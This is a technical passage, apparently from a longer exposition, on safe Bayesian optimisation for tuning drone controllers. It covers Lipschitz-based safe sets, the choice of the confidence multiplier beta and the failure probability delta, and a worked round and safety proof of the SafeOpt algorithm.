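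With several constraints, the loss can be larger than the margin. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025) bounds the regret using the distance between the best response and the shrunken version of the safe set to which uncertainty confines the learner. This distance depends on the safe set's shape. If two straight limits meet at a right angle and each moves inwards by a margin w, the corner retreats by 1.4w. If they meet at 30 degrees, it retreats by 3.9w. A drone whose best gains lie in a sharp corner between a tracking limit and a rotation limit would have to use gains several times the margin away from the best ones.

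For full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the state of the system, *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) proves a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm that must be safe at every step of every episode. The bound is of order H/Δ_c², where H is the number of steps in an episode and Δ_c is a parameter of the safety problem. Halving Δ_c therefore quadruples the bound. The bound doesn't grow with the number of episodes, so it matters most in short runs, such as tuning runs on real hardware.

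Part of the conflict between return and safety would remain even if unsafe trials did no damage. An engineer with plenty of spare drones must still use noisy measurements to show that the final controller is safe. The theory of constrained Markov decision processes distinguishes *relaxed feasibility*, where the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, from *strict feasibility*, where it may not. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that the relaxed version needs no more samples than learning without a constraint, up to logarithmic factors. For the strict version, the paper's bound is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ is the margin by which the safest available policy meets the constraint. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the factor is 10,000.

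That comparison is between upper bounds, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves a matching lower bound for a closely related setting, with the same 1/ζ² dependence. Strict feasibility is therefore inherently harder, and it gets harder as the safe region shrinks. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) achieves strict feasibility by tightening the limit that the estimates have to meet, as the engineer did with her one gain. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) reports a similar pattern in the search for the best of several options, where methods that find good options quickly can guarantee safety only up to a given precision.

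### How far safe steps can reach

The engineer with one gain will never certify 0.8 itself, so it would be unfair to judge a safe method against it. Sui and colleagues define a fairer benchmark by asking what a learner could certify if it knew every constraint to within an accuracy ε on the policies it may already fly. (This ε is a fixed number, unlike the random measurement errors.) For a set S of such policies, one round of certification gives

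$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \bigcap_{i=1}^{q} \left\{ a \in \mathcal{A} : g_i(a') - \varepsilon - L\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } a' \in S \right\}$$

This is the form that Berkenkamp and colleagues use for several constraints. The operator adds a policy a if, for every constraint, some policy a′ in S has enough room to spare. It must have enough to cover both the measurement error ε and the most that the constraint could fall between a′ and a. The new policies may then certify others, so one applies the operator again and again, starting from S₀. The limit is the *safely reachable set*, written R̄_ε(S₀), and the best return in it is

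$$f^*_\varepsilon = \max_{a \in \bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)} f(a)$$

If the constraints are known only to within ε and the Lipschitz constant is the only other information available, no method can certify a policy outside this set.

In the one-gain example, each round halves the remaining distance to 0.8 − ε, so f*_ε = 0.8 − ε. The margin w corresponds to ε, and the distance left when her trials run out is the part of the reachable set she didn't explore. A larger L would slow her down without changing the limit, but on a grid of gains it can change the limit too. For example, if the gains come in steps of 0.05 and L = 2, she needs 0.1 of room for each step, so even with perfect measurements she stops at 0.75, although 0.80 is safe.

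The benchmark depends on what the learner assumes. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) does not use the Lipschitz constant and counts a policy as reachable if, under every well-behaved Gaussian process, safe steps lead to it from the starting point.

Now suppose that g becomes positive again at higher gains, so that everything from 1.2 to 1.6 is also safe. The best return there is 1.6, twice what she can get below 0.8, but she will never reach it. Let a′ be a gain below the gap, a one above it, and b an unsafe gain in between. Since g(b) < 0 and g changes by at most L per unit,

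$$g(a') \le g(b) + L|a' - b| < L|a' - b| < L|a' - a|$$

The room at a′ is therefore always too small to certify a, however accurately she measures it. Her measurements below the gap would look the same if the second safe region didn't exist. With two gains, she may be able to go around an unsafe patch through safe settings, but an unsafe band across the whole search range blocks her just as the gap does. Some later methods try to cross such gaps by stopping risky experiments early. One of them, *GoSafe* (2021), can therefore reach a larger set of settings, but it still finds the global optimum only if that set contains it.

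### Why some assumption is unavoidable

All of this depends on L, which the engineer had to assume. If she had assumed L = 0.5, she would have certified a gain of 1.25 after the first of her four batches, even though g is −0.45 there. One might therefore want a method that learns from the data alone, without such an assumption.

A method that kept the joint guarantee for every possible constraint function would be useless, because it would rarely try a gain outside the initial safe set. For any drone, we can imagine a twin that behaves identically at the gains in that set but is unsafe at all others. Until the learner tries a gain outside the set, both drones produce the same data with the same probabilities, so the learner is equally likely to leave the set on either drone. Leaving is a violation on the twin, so it can happen with probability at most δ. The same limit therefore applies to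 the original drone, even if every gain on it is safe. With δ = 0.05, the learner would have to stay within the initial safe set in at least 95 per cent of runs.

Sui and colleagues call the problem without assumptions "clearly a hopeless task". A *regularity assumption* limits how abruptly the constraint can change between neighbouring policies. Berkenkamp and colleagues set this limit with a norm bound B, and add a Lipschitz constant in the version of the algorithm that they prove finds the reachable optimum. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* proposes using a Lipschitz bound and a hard upper limit on the noise instead, because control engineers can often justify both from physics or simulation. Whichever assumption the engineer picks, it has to come from outside the flight data, because safe flights can't rule out a sudden drop in the constraint value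 at the next gain.

The learner needs further knowledge when the system's state can change. Shi and colleagues assume that it knows in advance which states each action could lead to, though not how likely they are. They argue that without this knowledge, no safe algorithm can bring its average loss per step towards zero. If the learner wrongly thinks that an action might lead to an unsafe state, it will never try that action, which may be the best one. If it overlooks an unsafe state that the action leads to, it will end up there.

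### When safety and return agree

Return and safety can conflict when trials are noisy, even though crashes also lower return. A crashed drone tracks its reference very badly, so a learner rewarded for good tracking already has a reason to avoid crashes.

The policy that maximizes return is often safe, since the highest-scoring controller must be safe if every dangerous one scores badly. But the learner can still crash during the trials, because it sees a controller's bad score only after running it. GP-UCB fell below the safety threshold in the film and spinal-cord tests, even though safety there was defined as a minimum return, so any choice with a high enough return was safe by definition.

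A safety margin does reduce return less when return and safety agree. When g(a) = f(a) − h, the policy with the highest return also has the most room to spare. Suppose the best return is 1 and the minimum h is 0.6. The best policy clears the threshold by 0.4, so a margin of 0.074 doesn't exclude it. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) studies a linear problem with such a threshold and a starting action known to be safe. Its regret bound grows like √T log T, about as slowly as without a constraint. The bound of Amani and colleagues for a best action on the edge of the safe set grows much faster, like T^(2/3). But if h were 0.95, the best policy would clear the threshold by only 0.05, and the same margin would exclude it. A region of poor returns between the starting policy and the best one would also still keep the learner from reaching the best one.

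On a real drone, the score has to get worse before the drone becomes dangerous. The first quadrotor score, which penalised violent motion as well as tracking error, met this requirement, while tracking error alone did not. Berkenkamp and colleagues flew 30 trials with this score without falling below the minimum. But the penalties meant that they were maximising a mixture of accuracy and gentleness, and the weights an engineer chooses for such a mixture determine how much tracking accuracy she gives up.

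The task also affects which settings are safe. When the quadrotor flew a circle at 1 metre per second, Berkenkamp and colleagues found that aggressive gains tracked it best and stayed within the limits on rotation and tracking error. At 1.8 metres per second, aggressive gains became unsafe because the drone fell behind the reference, and the best settings had lower gains. Reducing the average tracking error improved the return and also helped meet a safety limit, but even the best settings only just met that limit.

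## Turning the confidence level into a safety margin

In the one-gain example, the margin w came from averaging many flights at the same gain. A Gaussian process lets the engineer use all her flights at once, including those at neighbouring gains, and the margin becomes β s(a). She may fly a policy if

$$\mu(a) - \beta\, s(a) \ge 0$$

for every constraint. The flights so far determine s(a), and the confidence level comes in through β.

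Suppose she wants to judge a single policy, chosen in advance, and looks at the data only once. If she trusts her Gaussian process prior and the noise is normal, the data leave g(a) normally distributed with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a). Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use the tail bound

$$\Pr\big(|g(a)-\mu(a)| > \beta\, s(a)\big) \le e^{-\beta^2/2}$$

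Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives β = √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 2.45 for δ = 0.05. The exact normal value is 1.96, so the formula gives a β a little larger than necessary.

In a tuning run she checks the data after every flight, which makes an ordinary confidence interval less reliable. A 95 per cent interval around the average of repeated measurements misses the true value 5 per cent of the time if she checks it once. If she checks it after each of 20 measurements, the chance that it misses at least once is about 25 per cent, and that chance approaches 100 per cent as she keeps measuring.

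She also chooses the policy after seeing the estimates, because its lower bound came out high, which is more likely when noise has pushed the estimate up. Suppose 100 policies are all just below the limit, with independent, normally distributed estimation errors. With β = 1.96, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking safe. The chance that at least one looks safe, and that she therefore flies a policy that is below the limit, is 92 per cent.

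Both problems go away if the bounds hold for all policies and all trials at once:

$$\Pr\big(|g(a)-\mu_{n-1}(a)| \le \beta_n\, s_{n-1}(a)\ \text{ for all } a \in \mathcal{A},\ n \ge 1\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The subscript n − 1 means that she computes the prediction for trial n from the flights before it. When this event occurs, the bounds hold however she picks the next policy and whenever she stops. Such bounds are called *uniform*, and there are two standard ways to find a β that makes them hold.

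### Dividing δ among policies and trials

Srinivas and colleagues use Boole's inequality. If 𝒜 contains a finite number |𝒜| of policies, the chance that any of their bounds fails at a given trial is at most |𝒜| e^(−β²/2). They then give trial n a share of δ proportional to 1/n². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the share 6δ/(π²n²) makes the total over infinitely many trials exactly δ. Solving for β gives

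$$\beta_n = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{|\mathcal{A}|\,\pi^2 n^2}{6\,\delta}}$$

(Srinivas and colleagues call the square of this number β, as do Berkenkamp and colleagues.)

For 100 policies and δ = 0.05, β is 4.0 at the first trial and 5.3 at the twentieth. As with the margin in the one-gain example, large changes in the inputs have small effects on β. At trial 20, using 10,000 policies instead of 100 raises β from 5.3 to 6.1. Keeping 100 policies but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it to 6.0.

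Any other division of δ also works if the shares add up to no more than δ. If the engineer knows she will stop after 30 flights, she can give each one δ/30, which makes β 4.7 throughout. The 1/n² schedule has a smaller β for the first four flights and a larger one from the fifth onwards, but it doesn't require her to fix the number of flights beforehand.

Boole's inequality doesn't account for the tendency of neighbouring policies to have correlated errors, so the bound is wider than it needs to be. It also gives no finite bound for a continuous range of gains, where |𝒜| is infinite. Srinivas and colleagues extend the result to continuous ranges by checking a grid that gets finer with every trial and assuming that functions drawn from the prior are unlikely to be very steep. This adds a term to β² that grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. On a real drone, it is simpler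 to search over a fixed grid.

All of this is a guarantee of the Bayesian kind, for drones drawn from the prior.

### Limiting the roughness of one fixed function

An engineer with a single prototype may prefer a guarantee for that drone. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, treat the function as fixed and unknown, and assume that its norm is at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds then hold for all policies and trials at once with

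$$\beta_n = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

Here γ is the *information gain*, a measure of how much n − 1 flights could reveal about the function. The formula doesn't include the number of policies, so it also covers a continuous range of controller gains.

The norm measures how rough a function is in the eyes of the chosen kernel. The functions it applies to are weighted sums of kernel bumps, g(a) = Σ αⱼ k(a, aⱼ), and their limits. For a finite sum, the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ). If k(a, a) = 1, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2. The norm limits how high the function can go, since |g(a)| ≤ B everywhere, and also how fast it can change:

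$$|g(a)-g(a')| \le B\sqrt{k(a,a)+k(a',a')-2k(a,a')}$$

With the Matérn kernel from the quadrotor tests, scaled so that κ = 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one length-scale must have a norm of at least 2.0. The minimum rises to 3.0 if the fall takes half a length-scale and to 12.2 if it takes a tenth. An engineer who sets B = 2 therefore assumes that the function never falls from 1 to −1 over a distance much shorter than one length-scale. This assumption depends on the kernel and its length-scale, so a value of B chosen for one kernel means little for another.

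No choice of B would cover the drones discussed earlier, where the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process. Such draws are rougher than functions with a finite norm, and Srinivas and colleagues note that the norm of a draw is infinite with probability one. Neither guarantee is therefore a special case of the other.

For B = 2, σ = 0.1 and γ = 5, the formula gives:

| Norm bound B | δ | β |
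|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.46 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2.51 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.46 |

Making the failure probability δ a hundred times smaller adds 0.10 to β, while doubling B adds 2. This is because β depends linearly on B but depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm, and the low noise level here shrinks the effect of δ further.

### Where the two terms come from

The error μ(a) − g(a) has two parts. The first is the gap between the prediction and the true function that would remain between flights even with perfect measurements, and it is at most B s(a). The second comes from noise and is harder to bound for all trials at once.

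Chowdhury and Gopalan consider, for any function h, the quantity

$$M_n(h) = \exp\left(\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\varepsilon_m h(a_m)}{\sigma} - \frac{h(a_m)^2}{2}\right]\right)$$

M starts at 1. Because the noise is sub-Gaussian, M's expected value after the next flight is never more than its current value, whatever policy the engineer picks. M therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that is at best fair. The gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, and in general M has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ. This bound covers every trial, so the engineer doesn't have to divide δ among them.

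Chowdhury and Gopalan then average M over functions h drawn from a Gaussian process. They use the process only as a mathematical device and don't assume that the drone's behavior was drawn from it. The average stays below 1/δ only if a certain weighted total of the errors is small. The noise affects the predictions only through this total, so bounding the total also bounds the noise part of the error at every policy, in proportion to s(a). The extra 1 under the root comes from an adjustment that lets the engineer fly the same policy more than once.

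### Information gain

After n flights, the information gained is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\det\left(\mathbf{I}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+\frac{s_{m-1}(a_m)^2}{\lambda}\right)$$

where λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes. Each flight adds an amount that depends on how uncertain its policy was beforehand. With κ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the first flight adds 2.31, and repeating it adds only 0.34.

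The γ in the formula for β is the largest value that any choice of n policies could give. According to Srinivas and colleagues, it grows no faster than (ln n)^(d+1) for the very smooth squared exponential kernel with d parameters. For the quadrotor's Matérn kernel with two gains, their bound grows like n^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

A safe search gains much less than this maximum, because it moves in short steps and its flights cluster together. In the extreme case, 20 flights with one policy gain 3.8, while 20 flights so far apart that they tell her nothing about each other gain 46. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore replaced γ with a quantity computed from the policies the learner actually tried. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, later pointed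 out that a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, published in 2012, already implied a bound at least as good:

$$\beta_n = B + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(\mathbf{I}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

The two agree whenever λ is below 1. Few people in machine learning had used the thesis result, and *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) rediscovered it. With B = 2, δ = 0.01 and λ = σ² = 0.01, this formula gives β = 6.1 for the 20 clustered flights, or 12.1 using the value for 20 unrelated flights.

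These formulas are a large improvement on the first norm-based bound. Srinivas and colleagues had proved in 2009 that, for noise with a hard limit σ, one can use

$$\beta_n = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_{n-1}\ln^3(n/\delta)}$$

For B = 2, γ = 5, δ = 0.01 and trial 20, the 2009 bound gives a margin of 812 standard deviations. The later formula gives 6.4 for the same information gain. The original SafeOpt analysis relied on the 2009 bound, and a learner using that margin would hardly ever try gains other than its starting ones.

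### Why values of β from different papers don't compare

The papers use different values for λ in the regression. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of trials, rather than the more obvious choice of the true noise variance, σ². The values of 2.41 to 2.51 above therefore apply only if she computes μ(a) and s(a) with λ close to 1. With σ = 0.1, this means treating each measurement as if its noise variance were a hundred times its true value. She would need about a hundred flights of one policy to reduce its s(a) to 0.1, whereas one flight is enough with λ = σ².

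*Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) also gives bounds for values of λ other than σ², and the formula from the thesis holds for any positive λ. It can therefore show what the choice does. After one flight, with B = 2, σ = 0.1, κ = 1 and δ = 0.01, it gives:

| | λ = 1 | λ = σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 2.31 | 5.72 |
| Margin β s(a) at the flown policy | 1.64 | 0.57 |
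| Margin a tenth of a length-scale away | 1.66 | 1.09 |
| Margin half a length-scale away | 1.93 | 3.57 |

The larger β comes with the smaller margin near the policy already flown, where a safe search takes its next step. Only the product β s(a) matters, so you can't judge how cautious the search is from β without also knowing the λ used to compute s(a).

Mixing conventions can invalidate the guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues base their bound on Chowdhury and Gopalan's, replacing σ√2 with 4σ, but they define s(a) with λ = σ², a combination the theorem doesn't cover. For σ = 0.1, they multiply the square root by 0.4, whereas the thesis formula would multiply it by √2. This didn't affect their quadrotor, because they didn't use the formula there.

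### Several constraints, one δ

With q constraints, the bounds on all of them must hold together. By Boole's inequality again, it is enough to use δ/q for each constraint. In the 100-policy example, adding a second constraint raises β at trial 20 from 5.31 to 5.44.

Berkenkamp and colleagues instead combine the return and all the constraints into one function h(a, i), where i = 0 selects the return and i = 1, …, q selects a constraint. They apply a single bound to h and compute the information gain for q + 1 measurements per flight. A kernel over both a and i can also model how two quantities are related, so that measuring one improves the prediction of the other.

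If the quantities are unrelated, combining them into one function gives a larger β than bounding them separately. The squared norms of the separate functions add up, so three functions of norm 2 make one function of norm 3.5, and their information gains add up too. With λ = σ², δ = 0.01 and an information gain of 5 for each function, β is 9.7 for the joint bound and 6.6 for separate bounds at δ/3. Separate bounds also remain valid when the errors within one flight are correlated.

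### Fixing β at 2

Most people who run these algorithms on hardware set β to a constant instead of computing it from the formulas. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that uses 2, 3 or 4, and they know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a valid bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on the quadrotor and interpreted a constant β as a rough limit on the risk per trial.

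That reading works if the engineer trusts the prior. The posterior already accounts for all the data that led her to pick a policy, so a policy whose lower bound is exactly zero has the same risk however she chose it. For β = 2, that risk is the normal tail beyond two standard deviations, 2.3 per cent for each constraint. If all 30 flights of a run were at this limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe policy would be 50 per cent. Most certified policies have lower bounds above zero, so the actual chance would normally be lower. With β = 3, the risk per flight is at most 0.13 per cent, which adds up to no more than 4 per cent over 30 flights. So β = 3 meets a 5 per cent joint guarantee for a short run with one constraint, provided that the prior is right. The earlier value of 4.7 is larger because it protects the bounds at all 100 policies, not only the ones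 she flies.

For a fixed function with a norm bound, there is no such argument. With λ = σ², the thesis formula gives a constant of at least √(2 ln(1/δ)), even with B = 0 and no flights. That exceeds 2 for every δ below 13.5 per cent. A constant of 2 may still work on a particular drone, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, the bounds with β = 2 failed to contain the true function in about 27 per cent of data sets.

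Small constants are appealing partly because they let the search find good policies sooner. Srinivas and colleagues found that GP-UCB performed better when they divided their β² by 5, which divides the multiplier by 2.2. They had no safety constraint, so bounds that were too narrow could only waste trials. In a safe search, the same adjustment can crash the drone, and the engineer can't find the right constant by experiment because the experiments have to be safe too.

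### Narrower margins and weaker assumptions

Recent work tries to make the valid bounds narrow enough that nobody needs to replace them. For normal noise, *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives an error bound and proves it is tighter than earlier ones under fairly mild assumptions, which enlarges the certified safe set. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a Bernstein-type inequality, which uses the variance of the noise as well as its worst case, so it can help when most errors are much smaller than the largest possible one. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, don't use the form β s(a). They estimate the expected highest and lowest values of the function over unseen inputs, and build local bounds from the geometry of the inputs. A bound on an expected extreme is weaker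 than one that holds with probability 1 − δ, so it can't simply replace β in a safe search.

All of these still require knowing how rough the function is. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) try to estimate B during the run. After each trial, their algorithm generates m random functions that fit the measurements so far, computes their norms, and takes one of the largest as B. It needs at least 130 random functions to give 99 per cent confidence that this B is large enough with probability 95 per cent. With δ = 0.01, the whole run is then safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent.

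The proof assumes that the norm of the real function is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. This is a strong assumption, similar to trusting a prior. Tokmak and colleagues chose how to generate the random functions, and the function for a drone with an unusually sharp stability limit might not resemble any of them. But guessing B before the first flight also assumes the drone is typical, and it uses no data to correct the guess.

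Another approach depends less on B but requires a hard limit on the noise. It uses optimisation to find the highest and lowest values that the function could take at a policy, given the measurements and the norm bound. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares these bounds with Gaussian process bounds on a test problem. Doubling the assumed norm bound from 1,200 to 2,400 raised the average distance between the upper and lower Gaussian process bounds from 1,090 to 2,158, but raised the distance between the optimised bounds only from 20.3 to 24.4. Doubling the noise limit had a larger effect on the optimised bounds, widening them from 20.3 to 36.4.

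If the engineer has a Lipschitz constant and a hard noise limit, she can guarantee safety without B or β. She can certify new gains as in the one-gain example, with the noise limit in place of the margin w. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* builds its algorithm LoSBO on this rule. The Gaussian process only suggests which safe policy to try next, so she can tune β for speed without affecting safety. There is no δ either, but she has to be certain of both the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit, and the error from gusts has no guaranteed maximum.

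### Choosing δ

The engineer needs a smaller joint δ if she tunes more drones, but not if she plans more flights. If she tunes 200 drones with δ = 1 per cent each, the average number of runs with an unsafe policy could be as high as two. To keep the chance of any such run across the fleet below 1 per cent, she needs δ = 0.005 per cent for each drone.

How small δ should be depends on what a failure costs compared with the return she loses to a wider margin. In the one-gain example with 64 trials in four batches, one can add the two up. If a failure costs C, in the same units as the return, the total to minimise is

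$$C\,\delta + \text{return lost}(\delta)$$

For C = 1, slightly more than the whole return of the best safe gain, the best δ is about 0.7 per cent, with a margin of 0.090. For C = 10 it is 0.06 per cent, with a margin of 0.105, and for C = 100 it is 0.005 per cent, with a margin of 0.119. The best δ falls roughly in proportion to the cost, while the margin hardly grows. The customary 5 per cent is therefore hard to justify when a failure destroys the drone. (The calculation treats δ as the actual failure rate. Since it is only an upper limit, the true optimum may be somewhat larger.)

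If a crash only means picking the drone out of a safety net, C may be close to zero. Fiedler and colleagues advise against SafeOpt-type algorithms in that case, because accepting a few crashes allows bolder exploration and can lead to a better final policy.

A very small δ is useful only if the norm bound B is right. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure of her bound faces a total risk of up to 5 per cent plus δ, so cutting δ from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the total from 6 to 5.1 per cent. Raising B reduces the larger part of that risk, but it increases β much more than cutting δ does. With λ = σ² = 0.01, an information gain of 5 and δ = 0.01, going from B = 2 to B = 4 raises β from 6.4 to 8.4. If B = 2 were correct, the same increase in β would bring δ down to about two in ten million.

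## Choosing the next trial

The margin β s(a) determines which policies the engineer may fly, but she still has to pick one for the next trial. A certified policy can be worth flying because it may have the best return, or because measuring its constraints more accurately may let her certify more policies. SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm of Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, selects the policy with the widest confidence bounds among those that could do either. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to several constraints under the name SafeOpt-MC.

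### One round of SafeOpt

Each round starts with new confidence bounds. Let i = 0 stand for the return and i = 1, …, q for the constraints. The interval for quantity i at policy a is

$$Q_n^i(a) = \left[\mu_{n-1}^i(a) - \beta_n s_{n-1}^i(a),\ \ \mu_{n-1}^i(a) + \beta_n s_{n-1}^i(a)\right]$$

New data can lower a lower bound as well as raise it, so SafeOpt intersects each interval with the earlier ones:

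$$C_n^i(a) = C_{n-1}^i(a) \cap Q_n^i(a)$$

The starting interval C₀ is [0, ∞) for the constraints at policies in the initial safe set, and the whole real line everywhere else. If the bounds hold at every trial, the true value lies in all the intervals and therefore in their intersection. The lower end l of the intersection can only rise and the upper end u can only fall, so a certified policy stays certified. (If an intersection ever comes out empty, at least one of the intervals was wrong.)

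The next step is to compute the certified safe set:

$$S_n = \bigcap_{i=1}^{q}\ \bigcup_{a \in S_{n-1}} \left\{ a' \in \mathcal{A} : l_n^i(a) - L\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0 \right\}$$

This step is the same as in the definition of the safely reachable set, except that the lower bound l replaces g − ε. Different constraints may rely on different policies.

Within S_n, the algorithm marks the *possible maximisers*, whose return could still be the highest:

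$$M_n = \left\{ a \in S_n : u_n^0(a) \ge \max_{a' \in S_n} l_n^0(a') \right\}$$

It also marks the *possible expanders*, which might certify a new policy if one of their constraints turned out to be as high as its upper bound:

$$G_n = \left\{ a \in S_n : u_n^i(a) - L\lVert a - a' \rVert \ge 0 \ \text{ for some } i \ge 1 \text{ and some } a' \in \mathcal{A} \setminus S_n \right\}$$

The engineer then flies the policy with the widest interval for any of the q + 1 quantities:

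$$a_n = \arg\max_{a \in M_n \cup G_n}\ \max_{i = 0,\dots,q} \left( u_n^i(a) - l_n^i(a) \right)$$

When she stops, she keeps the certified policy with the highest lower bound on return:

$$\hat a_n = \arg\max_{a \in S_n} l_n^0(a)$$

Here is one round worked by hand, with a single gain a, one constraint and L = 2. Before this round, only a = 0.2 was certified.

| Gain a | Bounds on f | Bounds on g | Certified | Possible maximiser | Possible expander | Widest interval |
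|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.15, 0.25] | [0.50, 0.70] | yes | no | yes | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | [0.26, 0.40] | [0.30, 0.70] | yes | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | [0.15, 0.65] | [0.05, 0.75] | yes | yes | yes | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | [0.05, 0.95] | [−0.20, 0.80] | no | – | – | – |

At a = 0.2, g is at least 0.50. Since g falls by at most 2 per unit of gain, this certifies every gain from 0.2 to 0.45, which includes 0.3 and 0.4 but not 0.5. The highest lower bound on return is 0.26, at a = 0.3. The return at 0.2 is at most 0.25, so 0.2 can't be the best gain. It is still a possible expander, because if g(0.2) were 0.70, it would certify 0.5 with a margin of 0.10. The interval for g at 0.4 is the widest, so the engineer flies 0.4. GP-UCB would have selected 0.5, where the return could be as high as 0.95 but g could be as low as −0.20.

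Suppose the flight narrows g(0.4) to [0.30, 0.50]. Between 0.4 and 0.5, g can fall by at most 0.2, which is less than the new lower bound of 0.30, so 0.5 becomes certified. If she had stopped before this flight, she would have kept 0.3 because the return at 0.4 might have been only 0.15, even though the middle of the return interval is higher there (0.40 against 0.33).

According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, this rule explores almost exclusively at first, because the most uncertain policies usually lie on the edge of the certified set. Once measurements come close to the safety limit, it alternates between refining the best policies and trying to expand the set. A simpler rule, similar to that of Schreiter et al., is to test the most uncertain certified policy, but this would also use trials on policies that cannot be the best and cannot help certify new ones.

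One weakness of the rule is that it compares widths in different units. If the engineer records tracking error in centimetres instead of metres, the intervals for the return become a hundred times wider, and the algorithm may choose flights almost entirely to learn about the return. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data, or scaling each width by the prior variance of its quantity.

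### The theorem

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite set of policies. It assumes that the initial safe set is non-empty and really safe, that L and the norm bound B are correct, that the noise is sub-Gaussian, and that β is large enough for all the confidence bounds to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements are true:

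$$g_i(a_n) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } n \ge 1 \text{ and } i = 1,\dots,q$$

$$f(\hat a_n) \ge f^*_\varepsilon - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } n \ge n^*$$

Every trial is safe, and after n* trials the recommended policy is within ε of the best return in the safely reachable set. The number n* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\beta_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{(q+1)n^*}} \ge \frac{8\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1\right)}{\varepsilon^2 \ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}$$

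where |R̄₀(S₀)| counts the policies that safe steps could reach with perfect measurements, and γ is the information gain for q + 1 measurements per trial.

With 100 reachable policies, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, β held at 3 and γ held at 5, n* is about 790,000, which is far too many drone flights to be practical. Over that many trials γ would grow, so the real figure is even larger. The bound is so high because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the certified set grows by one policy at a time and each addition needs a full round of measurements. For a run of 30 flights, the theorem's safety guarantee therefore still holds, but its guarantee about the return is not useful.

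### Why safety doesn't depend on the selection rule

The safety proof is one line. Suppose all the confidence bounds hold, and a′ is in the certified set. For each constraint there is then a policy a with

$$0 \le l_n^i(a) - L\lVert a - a' \rVert \le g_i(a) - L\lVert a - a' \rVert \le g_i(a')$$

The first inequality is the condition for entering the set, the second holds because l is a valid lower bound, and the third follows from the Lipschitz constant. The starting intervals include the assumption that S₀ is safe, since they are set so that g is non-negative there.

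This argument does not use M_n, G_n or the widths. The engineer could choose among the certified policies at random, or overrule the algorithm whenever she liked, and every trial would still be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Her choices would, however, affect the return. If she flew the starting gains every time, she would be just as safe but would learn little about any other policy.

To show that the search finds a good policy, the proof has to use the selection rule. Suppose the certified set doesn't change for m trials. Upper bounds only fall and lower bounds only rise, so policies can leave M_n ∪ G_n but none can join. Each trial measures the most uncertain policy in that group. Measuring a very uncertain policy yields a lot of information, and γ limits the total, so no interval in the group can stay wide for long. After m trials, the width w of the widest is at most

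$$w \le \sqrt{\frac{8\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_{(q+1)n}}{m\,\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}}$$

Eventually w drops below ε. If a reachable policy were still uncertified, then some new policy would have, for each constraint, a certified neighbour whose true value is high enough to certify it by a margin of ε. Each such neighbour's upper bound is at least its true value, so the neighbour is a possible expander and its interval is narrower than ε. Its lower bound is therefore also high enough, and the new policy enters the set. So the set grows unless it already contains every reachable policy, and it can grow only a finite number of times.

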